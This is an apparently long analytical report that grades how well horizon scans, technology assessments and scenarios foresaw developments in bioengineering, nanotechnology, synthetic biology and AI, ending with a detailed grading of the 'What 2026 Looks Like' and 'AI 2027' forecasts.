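This scan comes closest of all to the hardest level of foresight, because the experts named the exact species, set a deadline and gave a rough likelihood. But their subject was easier than AI. They could list the candidates in advance and look up which neighbouring countries already had them, and species found in more of those countries were more likely to arrive. The nearest equivalent in AI is an ability that one company's model already has and that cheaper models will probably gain. When an ability appears for the first time anywhere, as on ARC-AGI-3, forecasters have no earlier case to check. Biologists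 face this problem too, since according to Peyton and colleagues, a quarter of invasive species worldwide had never invaded anywhere before. They doubt that a scan can ever catch every arrival.

### Grading the bioengineering scans

Nobody has evaluated the two bioengineering scans in the same way. Kemp and colleagues mention a few developments since 2017, but they told their reviewers that a comprehensive check would need a separate article. The table grades five issues by the levels of foresight. The organisers sorted issues into three periods by when they expected each to become relevant, but gave no probabilities, so none of the five can fully reach the third level.

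| Issue | Scan and expected period | What happened | Topic | Specific ability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, under 5 years | Birth of gene-edited twins announced, November 2018 | Yes | Mostly | Right |
| Platform technologies for pandemics | 2017, over 10 years | COVID-19 vaccines from existing platforms, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Far too late |
| Designing proteins by function | 2020, under 5 years | AlphaFold 2, November 2020; Nobel Prize for protein design, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Right |
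| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020, over 10 years | Gene-edited pig heart transplanted into a patient, January 2022 | Yes | Yes | Probably too late |
| Defence agencies' research | 2017, under 5 years | Funding stayed high | Yes | None named | Cannot be graded |

The first row shows a good result. The 2017 summary discusses heritable changes to embryos and warns that parents or states might use them to give the next generation an advantage. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. (Kemp and colleagues date this to late 2019, which would double the time between the scan's publication and the event.) Scientists had already edited human embryos in the laboratory by the time of the scan, so bringing an edited embryo to birth depended more on a researcher's willingness to do it than on a new ability.

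The vaccine row shows how misleading the periods can be. A platform technology is a standard base that developers adapt to each new disease instead of starting afresh. The 2017 panel saw that this could greatly speed up the response to a pandemic, but expected it to matter most after 2027. Britain and the United States authorised their first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Those vaccines used messenger RNA, while the summary's examples were standard components for influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants. A health ministry that had planned by the panel's periods would have left platform technologies until last, although the panel could hardly have foreseen when a pandemic would strike or how much governments would spend on vaccines.

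Wintle and colleagues warned that relevance is a "subjective and fuzzy measure", so the periods are hard to prove wrong. Supporters of the 2020 scan could say that pig organs will not be relevant until hospitals use them routinely, in which case "over 10 years" may prove correct.

Protein design is the most interesting row for AI because the sudden gain came from machine learning. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. The 2020 panel noted that machine learning had become much better at predicting these shapes, and thought this might revolutionize the design of proteins for chosen tasks. Thirteen months after the panel's workshop, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

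However, the panel had already seen the trend begin when an earlier version of AlphaFold won an international prediction contest in December 2018, ten months before the workshop. The 2017 scan's final list has no entry on predicting protein shapes. The method therefore missed the first jump and anticipated the second, larger one only after the first had revealed the trend.

These five rows are not a fair sample because issues with famous outcomes are the easiest to grade and are more likely to be hits. A proper hit rate would require grading all 40 issues.

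### Issues that can hardly fail

The last row of the table illustrates a common problem. The 2017 list includes "accelerating" research by defence agencies, which were already paying for most American synthetic biology. In their update, Kemp and colleagues report that military funding "remained substantial". Funding that stays the same isn't accelerating, yet it appears among the developments that followed from the list. Another entry, on corporate espionage and biocrime, is that the theft of biological material and data will become more widespread. Because the industry is growing and there is no earlier figure to compare against, it is very unlikely that anyone could show the opposite.

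Stating an issue more precisely makes it possible to check whether it was right. The 2017 panel warned that criminals might use engineered yeast to brew opiates, and placed this five to ten years away. It could instead have given a 20% chance that police would find such a laboratory by the end of 2027. A police force could use that estimate to decide how seriously to take the threat, and with 20 such forecasts, readers could check whether the panel's probabilities were any good.

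Organisers know that vagueness is a weakness. Sutherland and Ockendon say the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, rather than general questions that are hard to respond to. But the scoring does not directly reward precision, and a participant who wants a proposal to survive has little reason to add a date.

### Who does the marking

The people who run horizon scans have also done most of the evaluations of their accuracy. Eight of the nine people who wrote the ten-year conservation review had sat on the original panel. Where possible, Peyton and colleagues had the experts who led each group in 2013 decide which species had arrived, but asked other specialists to check the results.

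This matters more when reviewers must decide whether a topic's effects were "moderate" or "low" than it does for species, since a hornet's nest is good evidence whoever finds it. Sutherland and Ockendon, who took part in the ten-year review, write that "almost all" of the 2009 issues had since increased in importance. The review itself counted three of the 15 as not having emerged, so "most" would have been more accurate.

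Independent graders could remove much of this doubt by scoring a mix of the issues a panel chose and those it rejected, without knowing which were which. If the chosen issues scored clearly higher, that would show the panel's judgement had some value. The bioengineering organisers kept records of both sets, so this test would be fairly easy to run.

### The events nobody listed

A panel's hit rate does not measure how much it missed. Of these evaluations, only the one on invasive species counts misses. Besides the 31 arrivals on the list, Peyton and colleagues found 112 non-native species that reached Britain between 2013 and 2022 but were not on it. The list therefore included 22% of all arrivals.

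That figure understates the panel's performance, because the experts were looking only for harmful species and most newcomers do little damage. A quick review suggested that 24 of the 112 may be harmful, with another 22 uncertain. If all 31 listed arrivals count as harmful, the panel caught 56% of the harmful species, or 40% if the uncertain ones are harmful too. The scan therefore missed around half of the species it was meant to find, even though its top ten had a 90% success rate.

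Peyton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Perhaps nobody knew that a species was harmful, how it travelled or that dealers were selling it, or the panel may have had no specialist in that group of species. A scan for AI could easily lack specialists too. After ten years of scans, Sutherland and Ockendon were still struggling to find participants with a good grasp of new technologies, and trade secrets would make the search even harder for frontier AI.

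Panels also discard some warnings. The 2017 group dropped xenobiology, the attempt to build life with a different chemistry, as too improbable or distant. Seven years later, a group of scientists warned that one form of it, mirror life, could be catastrophic. Wintle and colleagues admit that such far-off possibilities can make good issues for a scan. Keeping them would have meant more false alarms, which a panel that reports only its hit rate has good reason to avoid.

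Misses are harder to count for a technology scan than for a species scan, because there is no national register of important developments. Somebody would have to make one without looking at the panel's list. For example, bioengineers who took no part in the 2017 scan could name the 20 most important developments of the following decade, and a researcher could check how many the panel had named. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland call for research into missed issues. Until somebody does it, we can't know whether the bioengineering panels caught most of the important developments or a small fraction.

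### Does novelty count against a known trend?

A panel that favours obscure topics could overlook a familiar trend just before it speeds up. This is a reasonable concern given the scale that Sutherland, Clout and colleagues used in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*, where the lowest mark, 1, was for topics that were either well known or unlikely to have much effect. A well-known trend with enormous consequences would therefore get the same mark as an obscure one with none.

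The bioengineering scans combined novelty, plausibility and impact in one score, so a low score could mean that an issue was unlikely, unimportant or already familiar. If a participant weighs the three equally and rates a well-known trend 900 for plausibility, 900 for impact and 100 for novelty, the trend averages 633. An obscure possibility rated 600, 600 and 900 averages 700 and ranks higher, although it is both less likely and less important. The organisers of the 2020 scan considered scoring the three criteria separately but decided against it, to spare participants the work and keep the results comparable with 2017.

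In practice the penalty seems to have been mild. On average, 70% of the 2020 participants had heard of any given issue, and 69% had heard of any given issue in the final 20. If novelty had dominated the scoring, the final issues would have been much less familiar than the rest. Human genome editing was not obscure in 2017 either. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland report that participants drift towards well-known topics, and that a firm chair has to stop them.

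Experts can also include a familiar trend in a scan if they find an unfamiliar consequence. The 2015 conservation scan included electric cars, which were already well known, because few people had considered how cleaner air and quieter roads would affect wild plants and songbirds. This approach works for side effects, but it doesn't help when a trend moves faster than expected, which is how many capability jumps look to people who already follow AI. A panel of specialists scoring language models could mark down continued scaling because they would all know about it already.

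Later scans have changed the rule. *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* accepts issues that are new or represent a "step-change in impact". This is sensible, but a panel can apply it only if someone already suspects that a step change is coming. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule, and two of its ten issues were about the use of AI, in fieldwork and in data analysis. Although the panel recognised that AI was changing quickly, its evidence that language models invent information was a set of error rates for ChatGPT 4 and Google's Bard, which were long out of date when the scan was published in March 2026.

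Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which searches for new issues, from "issue-centred" scanning, which watches known ones for signs that they are growing. Issue-centred scanning need not mark issues down for being familiar, and it suits AI better because scores and spending change from month to month, while most panels meet once a year or less. Where people want forecasts of precisely defined events and have past data, Wintle and colleagues recommend trend analysis, which they say will probably be more accurate than a panel's judgement and which forecasters can combine with it.

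## What technology assessment foresaw in nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Technology assessors usually spend months on a single field, question the people working in it and write a long report, whereas a horizon-scanning panel gives each topic a paragraph or two. Assessors therefore have a better chance of naming a specific ability or harm. In nanotechnology and synthetic biology they named some, including a cancer risk that first showed up in animals four years later. But they seem not to have foreseen cheap, precise gene editing, the closest thing in recent biology to a capability jump.

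### From scope to policy options

Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2007), in *Synthetic Genomics*, examined the risks of making long stretches of DNA from chemicals. Their 20-month study went through the usual stages of an assessment:

1. Scoping. The assessors decide what to study and which questions to ask. Garfinkel and colleagues chose the safety and security of DNA synthesis.
2. Evidence review. They commissioned papers from experts and surveyed the industry, finding at least 45 firms worldwide that could make DNA as long as a gene.
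3. Outside input. The four authors worked with a core group of 14 other people, held three expert workshops and presented draft options to a large invited meeting. Some assessors also consult the public.
4. Policy options. They drew up 17, from a laboratory safety manual to licences for owning a DNA-making machine. They rated each option on how well it would prevent accidents and attacks, what it would cost and whether it would hold back research.

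Garfinkel and colleagues recommended none of the options, because the choice depends on how much risk a politician is willing to accept. Their ratings show which options do better on each goal, but not by how much.

Foresight depends mostly on an assessment's scope, because assessors seldom find what they have agreed to exclude. In its response, *Syns of Omission* (2007), the ETC Group, a campaigning organization, complained that the study "fails to address wider societal concerns". A narrow scope can also cause assessors to miss new techniques. People who study how to write new DNA have no particular reason to look for better ways of editing the DNA an organism already has.

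### Grey goo and carbon nanotubes

In 1986, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom. He warned that if such machines could also copy themselves, they might consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". By 2003 Prince Charles had taken up the fear, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess nanotechnology as a whole. Their panel published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004.

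The panel did not take seriously the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying nanomachines spread out of control. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the panel, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) that the physicists could deal with the story from first principles. They have been right so far. Chemists have built molecular motors, work that won three of them a Nobel Prize in 2016, but these motors can't copy themselves. The panel deserves credit for avoiding a false alarm, which would be missed by counting only the developments it correctly predicted.

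Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne, in *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation*, describe how concern shifted rapidly from grey goo to the toxicity of very small particles. On toxicity, the panel could not reason from first principles, because scientists barely understood how such particles affect cells. Seaton says the members had to "rack our brains" for possible hazards. They looked for familiar materials with a similar shape, and chose air pollution as the model for roughly spherical particles and asbestos for carbon nanotubes.

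A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, and some types are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. According to *A systematic review on the state-of-the-art and research gaps*, studies in mice have found that the immune system can't clear rigid nanotubes longer than about 0.015 millimetres. Asbestos fibres that stay in the body can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs.

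In 2008, Japanese researchers reported that MWCNT-7, a type of multi-walled carbon nanotube, caused mesothelioma when they injected it into the abdomens of mice. Critics objected to the dose, the preparation of the particles and the choice of mouse, but a second Tokyo laboratory then reported mesothelioma too, according to *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*. Many more studies have since found lung damage in rodents, as *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* notes. The World Health Organization's cancer agency now lists MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It considers the evidence on all other multi-walled nanotubes too weak to classify them, according to *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025).

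This was a hit at the middle level of foresight, with a lead time of four years. The panel named the material, the kind of harm and the reason to expect it, but gave no date or probability. Others had already worried about workers inhaling nanotubes before commercial production began. The supporting evidence comes from animals rather than people. In 2009 Seaton knew of nobody harmed by nanotechnology, but that was weak reassurance because asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer. *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes*, from March 2026, still describes the toxicology as conflicting.

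### The products in the shops

The same panel missed a much more ordinary development, the widespread use of nanoscale silver in consumer products. Andrew Maynard, who had given the panel comments while working for the US government, pointed this out in the Responsible Nano Forum's review. Silver kills bacteria, and manufacturers were soon putting tiny particles of it into socks and food containers. The panel's scientists could reason about how a material might affect the lungs, but the spread of silver depended on what companies thought they could sell.

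In 2005 the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which kept a public inventory of such products. By late 2006 the inventory had more than 300 entries, and silver became the most common material listed. Loveridge (2016), in *Assessing the societal implications of emerging technologies*, reports the criticism that the inventory was biased towards the present. That criticism is correct, though a list of products already on sale can still show assessors what they have overlooked. The inventory reaches none of the levels of foresight, because its compilers could add a product only after a company had launched it.

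Arizona State University's centre is harder to grade because it rejected prediction. It can be credited with naming a topic, since Guston reports that its searches of publication and patent databases revealed intense scientific interest in combining nanotechnology with brain research, which some informed observers had played down. The centre had little chance to say anything about toxic particles, because it received $6.2 million instead of the roughly $13 million it had planned for over five years, and dropped two research themes, including environmental health and safety.

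### A trillion dollars, or 26 billion

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation published a forecast that nanotechnology would be worth about a trillion dollars a year within 10 to 15 years. The forecast gave a number and a date, so it should be easy to check.

The consultancy Lux Research counted more than $1 trillion in revenue from "nano-enabled" products in 2013, according to PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*. That would make the forecast for 2011 to 2016 correct. But IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* describes another market study's forecast of only $26 billion in sales for 2015, about a fortieth as much.

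Most of the gap comes from what the analysts count. If a $30,000 car has a nanoscale coating worth $60, one analyst adds $30,000 to the market and another adds $60. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* blames the foundation's figure on "highly inflationary" data collection. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, also used a broad definition, counting what the new knowledge "underpinned", and put the 2009 world market at about a quarter of a trillion dollars. Such a forecast reaches the hardest level of foresight only if the forecaster says beforehand which sales count and how likely the total is.

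### Five safety goals with deadlines

In 2006 Maynard, by then at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, and 13 other scientists set five goals for making nanotechnology safe. Ten years later he and Robert Aitken, another of the 14, reviewed the results. The table is based on Warheit's (2018) summary of their review in *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures*.

| Goal | Deadline | Progress by 2016 |
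|---|---|---|
| Research programmes aimed at risk | 2007 | Considerable, in the US and Europe |
| Ways to assess a product's effects over its whole life | 2011 | Many publications |
| Tests of toxicity | 2011 to 2021 | Many publications; work on standard methods |
| Instruments to measure particles in air and water | 2009 to 2016 | Little |
| Models that predict effects on health and nature | 2016 | Little |

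These were goals rather than forecasts, but a scientist who sets a three-year deadline for a cheap personal air sampler presumably thinks three years is enough to build one. The group did best where governments could make progress by funding more research, and worst where progress required inventing a new instrument or a reliable model. The successes are also less certain than they look, because the number of publications measures researchers' effort rather than what they learned.

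Money for safety research was also short. According to *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*, about 5% of the US government's $1.78 billion nanotechnology research budget for 2010, or about $89 million, went to health, safety and the environment. Warheit puts the cost of one long-term inhalation study at about $2 million. The entire sum would have paid for about 44 such studies, and carbon nanotubes alone come in many varieties.

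Maynard and Aitken were assessing their own goals, and Warheit had also signed the 2006 proposal, but they were not especially generous. In a passage quoted in the Institute of Occupational Medicine's *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* (2016), Maynard and Aitken suggest widening the goals to cover other materials and call the widened set "as relevant today as it was ten years ago".

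### Synthetic biology before CRISPR

Synthetic biologists apply engineering methods to living things, often by designing DNA on a computer and having a machine make it. In October 2007, the longest synthetic strand that Garfinkel and colleagues knew of had 52,000 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. They expected scientists to construct the complete DNA of a bacterium "some time in the near future". The J. Craig Venter Institute reported doing so in January 2008, with about 580,000 base pairs. In May 2010, it announced that it had put a synthetic bacterial genome of 1.08 million base pairs into a cell, which then reproduced.

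The assessors named a specific ability and got the timing roughly right. They had an advantage, since two of the four worked at the Venter Institute. The trend was also easy to see, because firms were making ever longer DNA strands at falling prices.

In response to the 2010 announcement, President Barack Obama ordered an assessment, which the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues published that December as *New Directions* (2010). The commission held public meetings in three cities and concluded that synthetic biology was capable of "significant but limited achievements posing limited risks". It also wrote, "We are ahead of the emerging science". It saw no need for new federal regulations but asked the government to keep the field under review.

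Eighteen months later, in June 2012, a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to turn CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Older gene-editing tools required designing a new protein for each target. With CRISPR, a scientist keeps the same protein and orders a short, cheap strand of RNA that matches the target. Within a year, several laboratories had used it to edit human cells.

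The commission's chapter on the science covers DNA synthesis, standard genetic parts and attempts to build cells from scratch, but mentions no gene-editing tool. The commission could have discussed gene editing, because researchers had edited human cells in 2005 with a method older than CRISPR. Without knowing about CRISPR, an assessor might even have asked what would happen if editing became a hundred times cheaper, and that question would have reached the middle level of foresight.

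Predicting when it would happen was harder. In 2007 food scientists showed that CRISPR protects yoghurt bacteria from viruses, and in November 2010 researchers reported that it does so by cutting the viruses' DNA. These were weak signals from a field that assessors of synthetic biology weren't watching, and nobody had yet shown that a scientist could choose where to cut. The commission noted that the price of DNA synthesis had fallen from about $30 to well under $1 per base pair in a decade. Extending that trend would not have helped anyone foresee CRISPR gene editing, much as a graph of model size did not help anyone foresee that models would be trained to reason.

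The commission also expected renewable energy to yield the first large-scale commercial products. Instead, some companies that had set out to make fuel, such as Amyris, turned to cosmetic ingredients and other expensive chemicals. The commission's main task was ethics, though, and the continuing review it asked for could have picked up CRISPR soon after 2012.

### Gene drives

CRISPR itself led to a much better warning. An altered gene normally passes to half of an animal's offspring, so it doesn't spread unless it helps them survive or breed. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose the drive always copies itself, does its carriers no harm, and animals mate at random. If r is the share of gene copies without the drive, the share in the next generation is

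r × r

because an animal passes on the ordinary version only if it received that version from both parents. If 1% of copies carry the drive at first, r falls from 99% to 72% after five generations, 8% after eight and under 1% after nine. A few released mosquitoes could therefore change a whole wild population.

The British geneticist Austin Burt had proposed a kind of gene drive in 2003, but scientists had no easy way to build one. In July 2014 Kenneth Oye, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that CRISPR would probably make gene drives practical in many species. They called for public discussion and better regulation before anyone released one. Esvelt and several of the others were working on the technology themselves.

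In March 2015, two researchers in California reported a CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies, and by the end of the year other teams had built them in mosquitoes. The warning had described this exact ability eight months before the March report, though it didn't predict a date. Eight months is too short for most legislation, but the scientists acted on the warning, and in August 2015 the California pair joined Esvelt and others in publishing shared safety precautions for laboratories.

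### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should create one. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

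Adamala had been trying to make mirror cells but gave up the work because of the danger. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, for two reasons. Chemists had made mirror versions of a few enzymes, but not of the ribosome, the large molecular machine that makes a cell's proteins. Also, nobody had built a living cell from non-living parts, even with ordinary molecules. An assessor can watch for each of these steps in the journals.

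Scientists and policymakers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Most of the debate is about where research should stop. A ban on making mirror cells would restrict little current research, since nobody can make one yet. A ban on mirror ribosomes would give more protection, but it would block research on drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror molecules in China, has objected to stopping that research to prevent an organism that remains far off.

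Nobody knows yet whether the warning about mirror bacteria was right. If scientists heed it and never create one, they may never find out how dangerous it would have been.

### Why these warnings came early

Oye's and Adamala's groups understood how gene drives and mirror bacteria would work before anyone had built them. Oye's group could work out from the rules of inheritance how a gene drive would spread, and Adamala's could work out from the shapes of molecules why a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system. Both could also list the technical steps that remained. People who might have built the technology raised concerns before it was built, and outsiders could not easily dismiss those concerns as ignorance.

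The other cases in this history suggest how much each of these conditions matters.

| Development | Mechanism known beforehand? | Remaining steps visible? | Who warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives | Yes | Yes | Likely inventors |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes | Likely inventors, with other experts |
| Cancer from carbon nanotubes | Partly, from asbestos | Yes, animal tests | The 2004 panel, among others |
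| Silver in consumer products | Yes | Hardly any remained | Not the 2004 panel |
| CRISPR gene editing | Only in part | No | Not the 2010 commission |

The nanotube warning did not depend on inventors, so outsiders with a good analogy can give a warning without inventors' help. Knowing the mechanism was not enough for silver, because the uncertainty was about business. Five well-known cases can't prove a rule, but a researcher could test it by listing technologies that met all the conditions and checking how many arrived without a warning.

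### Which conditions hold for large AI models

The lack of a known mechanism is the weakest point. Howe could forecast when small models would learn to copy because researchers had already found the parts responsible, but nobody has a similar account of how a large model becomes able to write a working cyberattack. Analogy helps somewhat in foreseeing the consequences, as it did when the 2004 panel reasoned from asbestos. Security experts know what a skilled human attacker does, so they can work out what a model with the same skill would do, but they can't use the analogy to tell which model will have that skill.

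Some of the technical steps in frontier AI are visible. Outsiders can see data centres being built, and testers can divide a network attack into stages, such as getting in, taking over more machines and stealing data, and measure how well a model performs each one. But a single training run can supply several missing skills at once, whereas the steps towards a mirror bacterium are separate projects that take years, and each produces a publication. If an attack has five stages and today's best model manages two, an assessor might expect a long wait for the other three, but the next model might manage all five.

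AI developers do warn about their products, sometimes loudly, but they can know less in advance than Esvelt did. He could describe a gene drive before building one because a gene drive does what its designer intends. Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, so the company could not have announced a plan to create the model's security skills and had to discover them by testing the finished model. Competition also gives AI developers a reason to keep promising methods secret, whereas Adamala's group had little to lose commercially by publishing.

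The conditions hold best for abilities that a developer is trying to create. OpenAI knew it was training o1 to reason, and a company that sets out to automate its own research also knows what ability it is aiming for. An assessor with access to such plans could name the intended ability months before the model existed. For unplanned abilities, the earliest dependable warning would come from tests on partly trained models, and the lead time would be the time left before the company put the model to use.

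## What scenarios foresaw, from nanotechnology to AI

Scenario writers can suppose that a new ability has arrived and work out what would follow, without knowing how it will arise. They may therefore not need the known mechanism that assessors of AI lack. Most scenario projects have not tried to foresee abilities, but two AI scenarios, published in 2021 and 2025, made detailed predictions with dates. People have since checked these predictions, and many of the technical ones were right.

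### Two ways to write a scenario

Governments usually build scenarios by combining several uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. With n uncertainties, this gives 2ⁿ possible futures, so three give eight and five give 32. They discard combinations that make little sense, keep a handful that differ widely, and write each one up as a short story.

The alternative is a single storyline, in which the author starts from the present and describes what happens next, year by year or month by month, with numbers where possible. A storyline this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to grade each claim separately. The dates and numbers make this possible.

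### Scenarios that nobody meant as forecasts

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed its scenario workshop in the early 1990s for a project on urban ecology. The organisers wrote scenarios of how towns might save water and energy and deal with waste, then brought together residents, officials, business people and technical experts. Participants criticised the scenarios, developed their own visions and drew up action plans. Because participants were supposed to replace the original scenarios, comparing those scenarios with later events would not show whether the workshop had succeeded.

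Arizona State University's centre wrote its NanoFutures product scenarios, such as the prison without bars, to get scientists and the public talking. Selin's scientists did put dates in their roadmaps, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of those dates with what happened.

Read, Kass and colleagues, in *Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies*, wanted to know which ways of governing nanotechnology in Europe would hold up until 2034. After talking to 27 people from industry, government, universities and campaign groups, they settled on three uncertainties:

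- Rule-making could be closed and reactive, or open and anticipatory.
- The rules could single out nanomaterials, or treat them like other substances.
- Decision-makers could wrongly think that the public rejected nanotechnology, or rightly think that it accepted it.

Read and colleagues kept four of the eight combinations, the ones they found plausible. All four pair the mistaken belief with special rules or the correct belief with general ones, which in effect merges two uncertainties into one. Actual regulation is already harder to classify, because since 2020 the European Union has mixed the two kinds of rule by requiring extra data on nanomaterials under its general chemicals law.

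At a workshop, 17 people, nine of them from industry, rated how well four tools of governance would work in each scenario.

| Tool | Nano-Phobia Phobia | Size Still Matters | Nano for Growth | Open Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Strongly positive | Moderately positive | Moderately positive | Moderately to strongly positive |
| Safety risk assessment | Neutral | Moderately positive | Weakly to moderately positive | Neutral |
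| Social and ethical assessment | Weakly positive | Weakly positive | Moderately negative | Weakly to moderately positive |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Strongly negative | Neutral | Neutral | Strongly positive |

Codes of conduct averaged zero across the four scenarios, on a scale from −3 to +3. They did very badly in the first scenario, where strict laws made them redundant, and very well in the last, so a planner who considered only one future could easily have misjudged them. Standards did well in all four, so Read and colleagues treated them as a safe choice.

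The ratings are opinions, and nobody can fully check the scenarios before 2034. None of the three uncertainties concerns what nanotechnology will be able to do, so even a perfect set of scenarios built on them could not have helped anyone foresee a new ability.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it alone over a weekend, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Nardo (2026) reviews its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that the technical ones mostly came true.

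Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to reason by writing "notes to self", then to work as agents, alone and in groups. He thought that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay back training runs costing over $100 million, and that the largest run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. He also called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. Nardo counts all of these as correct.

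The political and cultural claims were much less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, one of them perhaps run by a Christian coalition. He thought that censorship and personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles, and that AI would change people's political views. He has since said that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. That error is partly technical, since the effect depends on how persuasive models are as well as on how voters react, so the technical and political claims overlap somewhat.

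The claim about written reasoning is the most impressive one on capability jumps. Kokotajlo named the technique three years before OpenAI released o1, and o3 used it to make its leap on ARC-AGI-1. The claim reaches the middle level of foresight. He had a weak signal, because people were already getting GPT-3 to write out its steps. He also gave no probabilities, and a reader could not have worked out from his story how much written reasoning would improve a model's score on puzzles.

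### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four colleagues published a more elaborate storyline, "AI 2027", in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming and then, during 2027, develops AI far beyond human ability. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the part set in 2025 with what happened and judged most of its descriptive claims to be on pace.

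AI 2027's best forecast was about hacking. In the scenario, the training that taught OpenBrain's model to write code and browse the web also made it a good hacker by late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, gained its security skills in much the same way. The scenario had therefore named both the ability and its cause a year ahead, and its date was only a few months too early. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, they still thought it unclear how well AI could hack without human help.

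Other claims were easier to make or less accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a long passage on how companies train models described what the companies were already doing. They had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead. Nardo notes that the storyline also has China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

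Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for numerical predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the storyline, and 0.5 means that an advance that takes six months in the storyline really takes twelve.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company was worth that much in June.

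Two of the measures show how hard such grading can be. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI works unaided, measures the time horizon of models on software tasks. Progress on this measure matched a central run of the team's forecasting model, with a multiplier of 1.04. But the graph published with the storyline showed faster growth because of an error, and against that graph the multiplier is 0.66. The team had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. After correcting that figure, they estimated that the speedup at the end of the year was about what they had originally estimated for the start.

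### How the average changes the grade

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the overall grade depends on how much those seven count. Suppose that all seven have a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, have 0.5. The average over single predictions is

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73

but the average over the five categories is

(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60

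The real figures also vary with the averaging method. Averaging by category, Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66%, and used about 65% as their headline figure. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer categories because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have. That is a good reason, and the choice gives them a lower score. Still, they would have done better to fix the weights when they published the storyline, before anyone knew which choice would look best.

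In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75%, a preliminary result that matches the February mean only by coincidence.

The difference matters when using the grade to correct the storyline's dates. An event dated T months after April 2025 should arrive after T/m months, where m is the multiplier. In the storyline, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication.

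| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | July update | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average in February therefore moves the start by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own corrected dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

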